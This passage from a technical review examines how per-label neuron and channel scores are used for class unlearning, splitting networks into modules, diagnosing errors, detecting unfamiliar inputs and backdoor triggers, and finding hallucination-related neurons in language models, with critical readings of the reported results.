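The mean activation across channels is 4 for every label. Channel 1 exceeds this on all three labels, so its IDF is log(4/4) = 0, and it scores zero for cat even though it is the most active channel on cats. Channel 2 exceeds the mean only on cats, so its IDF is log(4/2) = 0.69. Its TF for cat is 5/12, which gives a score of 0.29. To unlearn cat, the method removes channel 2. To unlearn dog, it removes channel 3 because that is the most specific channel available, even though trucks activate it just as strongly.

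Wang and colleagues removed roughly the top 5% to 15% of channels, depending on the network and dataset, and then fine-tuned the network on the remaining labels. Pruning reduced accuracy on the forgotten label to zero in every network. The table shows accuracy on the remaining labels.

| Network and dataset | Before | After pruning | After fine-tuning | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
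| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 20.8% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 11.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 17.8% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 5.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |

The final networks match retrained ones and took about a ninth of the training rounds. But the pruning itself was hardly selective. A network that gives every image the same label scores 11.1% when there are nine equally common labels, so the pruned ResNet56 was probably doing this. Fine-tuning then restored accuracy on the kept labels, using no examples of the forgotten one. Wang and colleagues did not try removing random channels before fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much the TF-IDF score contributed.

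A later method avoids the collapse by changing how the network learns. In *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, Gong, Yang and Tang (2025) add a training penalty that pushes the filters in each layer towards orthogonality, so that different filters detect different patterns. They score each channel by its average peak activation on the target label minus the same average on the other labels. To unlearn the label, they shrink the weights of the top-scoring channels, shrinking higher-ranked channels more, and do no fine-tuning. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

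| Channels weakened | Forgotten label, ordinary training | Kept labels, ordinary training | Forgotten label, orthogonal training | Kept labels, orthogonal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.4% | 92.3% | 78.7% | 93.8% |
| 3% | 76.4% | 92.2% | 16.1% | 91.9% |
| 5% | 43.3% | 89.6% | 0.0% | 90.3% |

With ordinary training, the network still recognises the label 43% of the time after 5% of the channels are weakened. Orthogonal training makes a label depend more heavily on its top channels, but the other labels also use them. When Gong, Yang and Tang set the weights of the same 5% to zero, accuracy on the kept labels fell from 90.3% to 66.5%.

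### Whether the label is gone

A network can stop predicting a label and still contain the information needed to recognise it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying well-known unlearning methods and then training a linear probe on the last hidden layer, using images of all labels. The figures are for unlearning one CIFAR-10 label.

| Network | Output accuracy on forgotten label | Probe accuracy on forgotten label |
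|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random labels for the forgotten images | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| SalUn, which does the same but changes only selected weights | 0.0% | 92.6% |
| NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forgotten images | 0.0% | 67.1% |
| Retrained without the forgotten label | 0.0% | 77.4% |

The last row is the control, a network trained without airplanes. A new probe can still recognise airplanes using the features this network learned from ships, birds and cars. A probe accuracy of 77% is therefore no sign that unlearning failed, but 92% is, because it exceeds what the other labels' features provide.

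Gao and colleagues trace the illusion to the output layer. After unlearning, the forgotten label's images still form a tight cluster of activations, but the label's output weights no longer point towards that cluster. Retraining only the output layer, with the hidden neurons unchanged, gave similar results, with about 93% accuracy on the kept labels and zero on the forgotten one. Zero accuracy on a label therefore doesn't show whether the network has specialised neurons. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that several methods suppress the forgotten label even more simply, by lowering the constant that the output layer adds to its logit.

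Two other studies from 2026 tested whether an unlearned label can be restored. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used sparse autoencoders on a vision transformer to find 20 features tied to birds. Silencing these features in the original network cut accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and barely affected the other labels. They then inserted the features' original values into networks that had each unlearned birds by one of 12 methods. Accuracy on birds rose from zero to 100% where the method was random relabelling, and to between 96% and almost 100% where it was retraining without bird images. It stayed at zero only with EU-K, which resets some of the layers.

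Jang and colleagues attribute the result for retraining to features left over from pretraining on a much larger collection of images. But they amplified the difference between the original and unlearned features tenfold, which may by itself have produced some of the bird predictions. The zero for EU-K could also mean that the reset layers no longer use the old features in the same way, rather than that all the information is gone.

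In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) test whether a network can recover a forgotten label without retraining on images. They generate random activation vectors and give the forgotten label to those for which the output layer's predictions are least certain. They then retrain the output layer on these vectors, together with vectors it confidently assigns to the kept labels, and measure recovery on real images of the forgotten label. Several unlearning methods left the label recoverable, but only some left it more recoverable than in a matching network retrained without it.

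Retraining removes the influence of particular images, which may be enough for a privacy request, but it doesn't stop someone from using the network's features to recognise the label again. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) tries to prevent this by moving the forgotten label's activations until they are distributed like those of the kept labels. This keeps accuracy on the forgotten label near zero even when someone trains a new classifier on the released features.

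Hatami and colleagues instead remove a direction from the weights of each layer. They take the forgotten label's mean activations and subtract the part that a combination of the kept labels' means can reproduce. If the kept labels have means of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the forgotten label has a mean of (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), what remains is (0, 0, 0.5). The edit makes the next layer's weights less sensitive to the third coordinate and leaves their sensitivity to the first two unchanged. The edits are weaker in early layers, which the labels share more. In a real network, the remaining direction usually mixes many neurons, so the method doesn't need any neuron to be specialised. The edited networks resembled retrained networks more closely than networks produced by some earlier methods did.

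### One module per label

Splitting does the opposite and keeps everything needed to recognise one label. *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2020) did this for small networks trained on four datasets of handwritten characters and clothing. Classifiers assembled from the modules, without retraining, were at least as accurate as ordinary ones. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) extended the idea to convolutional networks, turning the section responsible for each label into a yes-or-no classifier. Splitting reduced accuracy slightly, but reusing or replacing modules within the same dataset raised accuracy above that of the original network. Part of the gain from reuse could arise because a classifier with fewer labels has an easier task.

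*Modularizing while Training* (2023) distinguishes two ways to choose a module's contents in a trained network. Activation-based methods score each neuron by how often its output is above zero on the label's examples, and keep the neurons that score above a threshold. Search-based methods try many candidate sets of neurons and judge each set partly by how well it recognises the label. Neither method requires specialised neurons, because a module can include shared ones. But every module that uses a shared neuron needs its own copy, so when many neurons are shared, each module is nearly as large as the whole network.

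The study's own solution is to train the network for separation from the start. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach further with MODA, which adds three terms to the training loss. The first rewards similar activations for images with the same label, the second rewards dissimilar activations for images with different labels, and the third penalises total activation. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. It is 0.8 for (2, 1) and (1, 2), where the same two neurons are active, and zero for (2, 0) and (0, 3), where different neurons are active.

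In the best cases, MODA's modules contained an average of 2.1% of the network's weights and overlapped by 1.4%, while the network kept its original accuracy. Modules from the 2023 method had up to 24 times as many weights, and classifiers assembled from them lost over 40% in accuracy without further training. Ngo and colleagues also replaced weak networks' modules with modules from stronger ones. Accuracy rose by 12.0% on average for the replaced label and by 3.5% for the others, compared with 0.9% and 2.0% for an earlier method, CNNSplitter. These gains depend on how weak the original network was, so they are better evidence that modules are interchangeable than of how good the modules are.

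In more recent work, the network learns which labels to group together. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) sends each image through only a few groups of neurons and encourages the network to use different groups for different images. On CIFAR-100 and a 100-label version of ImageNet, accuracy stayed close to normal, and the groups came to specialise in broad categories such as dogs or vehicles and could also work alone. When every group processed every image during training, the groups still specialised but came to rely on one another, so a group that responds mainly to dogs may not be able to recognise dogs by itself.

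### Sharing between labels

Pruning should keep a shared neuron because several labels depend on it. Unlearning has to leave it in place because the kept labels depend on it, and splitting has to copy it. The three uses also measure sharing differently.

Zhang's circuits give the most direct count of specialised and shared nodes. Each of the 100 circuits contains 15% of the nodes on average, so the average node belongs to 15 circuits. Nodes that belong to only one circuit can make up at most 1% of the network per label, or about a fifteenth of an average circuit. 2.7% of all nodes appear in at least 90 of the circuits, 14 times as many as in random circuits of the same sizes. Relative to circuit size, this common core was about the same after 70% pruning and 11% larger after 90%. A circuit may include nodes that aren't needed to recognise its label, so these figures probably overstate how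 many nodes are needed for each label.

Silencing a label's top channels harms the other labels that use them. Unlearning also shows a kind of sharing that counting neurons would not reveal. A probe can recognise a label even in a network that never trained on it, where no neuron could have specialised in that label, because the features learned for other labels are enough to identify it.

The work on splitting shows that networks can do without much of this sharing. MODA's networks reach normal accuracy with little overlap between labels, and orthogonal training makes a label's channels easier to isolate. Ordinary training does not encourage separation between labels, so heavy overlap is not evidence that the task requires it.

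Some of the overlap may also disappear when researchers look at directions instead of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested whether different computations use separate neurons, separate subspaces after rotating the activations, or subspaces that a more general linear map can separate. In vision models, language models and recurrent networks, they often found separate subspaces where no neuron was specialised, and removing one subspace selectively disrupted its computation. Unlearning by direction could therefore be selective in networks where unlearning by channel is not.

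## Diagnosing errors, unfamiliar inputs and planted triggers by label

Besides guiding pruning, unlearning and splitting, per-label scores can help diagnose a network. They can help show why it confuses two labels, whether an input fits any of its labels, or whether someone tampered with its training data. Researchers have used similar rankings in language models, mostly to tell true answers from false ones.

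### Neurons behind a recurring confusion

Suppose a classifier often labels cats as dogs. In the last hidden layer, a first diagnosis takes one multiplication per neuron. Apart from any constants, the dog logit's lead over the cat logit is the sum over neurons of

activation × (weight for dog − weight for cat)

A neuron with an activation of 2 and weights of 1.5 for dog and 0.5 for cat adds 2 to the dog score's lead over the cat score. When the network misclassifies cats as dogs, the neurons that add the most to this lead contribute most to the mistake.

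This calculation doesn't cover earlier layers, and silencing neurons one at a time misses those that duplicate each other. The Shapley value, which Dixit and colleagues used on digit networks, avoids both problems. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) showed in *Neuron Shapley* how to estimate it for every channel in a large image classifier. The user chooses a score, such as overall accuracy, recall for one label or the number of cats labelled as dogs. A channel's value is the average change in the score when that channel is silenced, taken over random orders of silencing all the channels.

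Suppose two channels both respond to floppy ears, and either one is enough to make the network label 30 of 100 cats as dogs. Silencing both cuts these errors to 10, but silencing only one changes nothing, so single-neuron ablation gives each a score of zero. If the calculation covers only these two channels, whichever is silenced second removes 20 errors. Each is second in half of the orders, so each has a value of 10.

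An exact calculation for Inception-v3, which has 17,216 channels, would have to test every possible subset. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put the channels in a random order and silence them one after another, fixing each at its mean output. Record the change in the score at each step.
2. Stop when the network performs so badly that further silencing hardly matters, and count the remaining changes as zero.
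3. Repeat with new orders, keeping a confidence interval for each channel's value. To find the top 100 channels, continue sampling only those whose interval contains the 100th-largest value, since the others are already clearly in or out.

On a smaller network, the third step reduced the samples needed from about 100,000 per channel to fewer than 10,000 for most channels. Stopping early saved nearly another factor of ten. Even so, Ghorbani and Zou name the amount of computation the method needs as its drawback.

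To find channels for a single label, they used the label's recall as the score and left out the 20% of channels that mattered most to overall accuracy. They tested the labels carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. Silencing a label's top 40 channels sharply reduced its recall and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Silencing ten channels reduced accuracy on carousels to 20%, and silencing 20 reduced it to 8%. When channels were ranked by conductance instead, the figures were 64% and 40%.

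The stable overall accuracy is weak evidence of specialisation because the method had already excluded the channels that matter most overall, and getting every image of one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. A label's top channels can still suggest what to check. For example, one of the top channels for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, so the network may miss a dumbbell lying alone on the floor.

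The clearest case of a recurring confusion is a network that predicted gender from photographs of faces. It labelled only 54.7% of black women correctly and the rest as men. Ghorbani and Zou scored each channel by its effect on accuracy on a dataset that equally represents black women, white women, black men and white men, then silenced the channels with the most negative scores. Accuracy on black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%.

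If the four groups are the same size, an average gain of 6.8 points means their gains add up to 27.2 points, which is what Black women alone gained. White women also gained substantially, so the two groups of men together must have lost about as many points as white women gained. The repair may have worked partly by making the network predict "female" more often. After any repair of this kind, researchers should check for errors in both directions between the two classes.

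### Inputs that fit no label

A classifier for cats, dogs and trucks has to give one of those labels even to a photograph of a guitar. Detectors for unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs calculate a confidence score for each input and reject those that score below a threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) measures detectors by their false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones.

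Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, lower this rate with a sensitivity matrix. Each entry is a neuron's contribution to a label's logit, averaged over all the training images. They keep the output weights with the largest entries, set the rest to zero, recalculate the logits and compute

score = log Σ exp(logit)

where the sum runs over the labels. The score is high if at least one logit is high.

Removing weights helps because unfamiliar images often activate neurons that contribute little on familiar ones, and these contributions can add up to a large logit. The table shows invented contributions to the truck logit. Only neurons 1 and 2 have large average contributions, so the method keeps their weights and removes those of the other two neurons.

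| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Logit, all weights | Logit, kept weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training image | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Truck | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Guitar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

If the cat and dog logits are zero, the truck scores 5.21 and the guitar 5.11 with all the weights, so any threshold between them leaves little margin. With only the kept weights, the truck scores 5.01 and the guitar 1.55. Images that pass the threshold can then go through the original output layer, so their predicted labels don't change.

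The next table gives false-positive rates for a DenseNet trained on each CIFAR dataset and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ReAct is an earlier method that caps large activations.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score, all weights | 26.6% | 68.5% | 58.4% |
| DICE | 20.8% | 49.7% | 34.8% |
| ReAct | 26.5% | 62.3% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, ReAct alone did better than DICE, and combining them reduced the share of unfamiliar images that went undetected to 27.3%.

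DICE's success is not strong evidence that each label depends on a few specialised neurons. On CIFAR-100, dropping a tenth of the weights gave a large improvement, and dropping more helped little further until almost none were left. DICE first drops the weights with the lowest average contributions, and Sun and Li found that these contributions vary widely on unfamiliar images. Much of the benefit therefore comes from removing a small set of noisy weights.

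Averaging over all the training images can also make a specialised neuron look unimportant. With 1,000 equally common labels, a neuron that adds 10 to the truck logit on trucks and nothing on other images has an average contribution of 0.01. DICE would keep a neuron that adds 0.1 on every image ahead of this specialised one.

*LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) uses Shapley values to select the neurons that contribute most to each label, and masks the rest. It also caps each activation, so the score depends mainly on how many of the label's usual neurons are active. Suppose a truck activates 18 of 20 such neurons at a strength of 1, and a guitar activates six at a strength of 3. Both totals are 18, but a cap of 1 reduces the guitar's total to 6. The method detected unfamiliar inputs better than earlier ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

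Neither method can easily reject an unfamiliar object that shares most of its features with a known label. A bus, for example, may activate the neurons for wheels and windscreens that usually support the label "truck". The threshold rejects 5% of familiar inputs overall, but most of these could belong to one or two labels, so researchers should report the rejection rate for each label.

### Labels with planted triggers

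An attacker who tampers with training data can make a classifier give one chosen label to any image that carries a particular mark, called a trigger. The classifier behaves normally on other images, so a defender can't detect the attack from test accuracy but can look for the chosen label.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) relies on the network using two different sets of features to predict the attacker's target label. If that label is truck, genuine examples have the features of trucks, while tampered examples might have the features of cats plus the trigger. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects its last-hidden-layer activations for each label. The defender then reduces the number of dimensions and splits each label's examples into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.

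The silhouette score measures how well the groups separate. For one example, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to examples in the same group and b is the average distance to those in the other group. Distances of 1 and 5 give 0.8, while distances of 3 and 4 give 0.25. If truck averages 0.8 and every other label about 0.25, the defender should inspect the examples labelled truck.

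K-means always returns two groups, even for clean data, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that examples with subtle triggers may not form a separate group. Variety within a label is also enough to cause a split, as with the merged label for airplanes and dogs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared the silhouette scores of clean image sets with those of sets that also contained triggers. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets had some of the highest, meaning they split clearly. These triggers exploited weaknesses left by normal training, so the defence may work better against planted ones.

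Another kind of defence searches, for each label, for the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to most images. If most labels require changing about 40 pixels and one requires only six, that label may have a planted trigger. Normally trained networks can have similar weaknesses, so this result is a reason to inspect the label but does not prove tampering. Because the search looks for small changes, it could also miss a trigger that covers a large part of the image.

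### Classifying text with selected neurons

In language models, researchers have mostly used per-label rankings to choose input neurons for a new classifier. In *SPIN*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) train an L1 probe on each layer of a frozen model. They keep the top neurons that make up a chosen share of each layer's weight mass, then train a final classifier on the selected neurons from all layers together.

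With the model Flan-T5-XL, this classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 96.1% accuracy, while one that used only the last layer reached 90.5%. The first classifier was just as accurate when it used only the first 60% of the layers. The difference between the two classifiers doesn't show how much selecting neurons helped, because the last-layer classifier also had no access to earlier layers. The tasks also had only two labels, and as explained earlier, any difference between the labels' rankings is meaningless in that case.

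### True and false answers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use the same approach to look for neurons tied to hallucination, in which a language model states something false as fact. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models each general-knowledge question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, and trained an L1 probe on these shares to recognise false answers. They called the neurons with positive weights, usually fewer than 0.1% of the total, "H-neurons".

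In Mistral-7B, these neurons identified false answers with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, without retraining, the figures were 75.5% and 59.4%. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neurons did worse than random ones on questions about things that don't exist.

A ranking like this shows which neurons help to separate the two sets of answers, but the sets can differ in more than correctness. Every question in the training data had either ten correct answers or ten wrong ones, so a neuron that responds to obscure topics could look like a hallucination neuron. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) found that certain activations consistently separated true from false answers to the same question, but that their values overlapped when the researchers pooled different questions. Comparing correct and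 wrong answers to the same question would reduce this problem.

*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranks neurons by the difference in their mean activation between the two labels, measured before the model starts its answer. The model has not yet written anything false for a neuron to respond to, so the ranking can reflect only the question and what the model has retrieved about it. On general-knowledge questions, the top neurons did better than random ones from the same layers, especially in small sets of four or eight. In sets of several thousand, chosen and tested on another dataset, random neurons did slightly better in all three models.

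In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four models answering medical questions, where random sets of about 300 neurons detected false answers as well as selected sets did. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random false answer higher than a random true one (0.5 for guessing).

The results pool four datasets with very different error rates. For example, the medical model Meditron answered 74% of questions wrongly in one dataset and 5% in another. Based on the published counts, a detector that recognised only which dataset a question came from would score 0.77 on Meditron, and the actual probe scored 0.80. For a general-purpose Llama model, the figures are 0.67 and 0.86, so that probe must detect more than the dataset. Some of the apparent redundancy may arise because many neurons indicate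 which dataset a question came from.

A single label for false answers can also combine unrelated kinds of error. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained L1 probes in six fields and tested each probe in every field. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so its ranking was mostly reversed. The tasks varied as much as the subjects. The financial task was to judge the tone of a sentence and the code task was to find security flaws, so many of these errors weren't invented facts. Transfer can work when the tasks are alike. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a probe trained on general-knowledge questions scored 0.868 on biomedical ones.

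The same study tested whether the H-neurons in a Gemma model were unique. Of the 22 it selected, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. At most a quarter of the neurons from an L1 probe were also among the top neurons from an L2 probe.

### Changing the neurons

Most of these studies also changed the neurons' activations, with mixed results. Gao and colleagues multiplied H-neuron activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's doubts and obey harmful instructions. This is evidence that the neurons affect compliance, but these tests didn't measure how often the models made up facts. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

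Tests that altered selected neurons found little effect on factual errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the neurons for a field, the rate of false answers in that field changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Vankadaru and colleagues changed the activations of selected neurons and found no significant advantage over controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of those tests had fewer than 50 false answers, too few to detect a small effect.

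In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, silencing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. The selection rule could explain why accuracy didn't improve. It kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any with negative weights, which count as evidence of a true answer. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights.

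Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for neurons that support true answers. Suppressing the neurons they found lowered scores both on TruthfulQA, the test used to find them, and on other tests. The drop could mean that these neurons support truthfulness in general, or that suppressing them damaged the model more broadly. Derogar Odolou and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their results show only that the neurons carry information.

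Researchers could learn more if they labelled false answers by type, such as invented names, wrong dates and accepted false premises. They could then rank neurons for each type and build a cross-effect matrix. If silencing the neurons ranked highest for wrong dates reduced only those errors and left correct answers intact, that would be much stronger evidence of specialisation than a high detection score.
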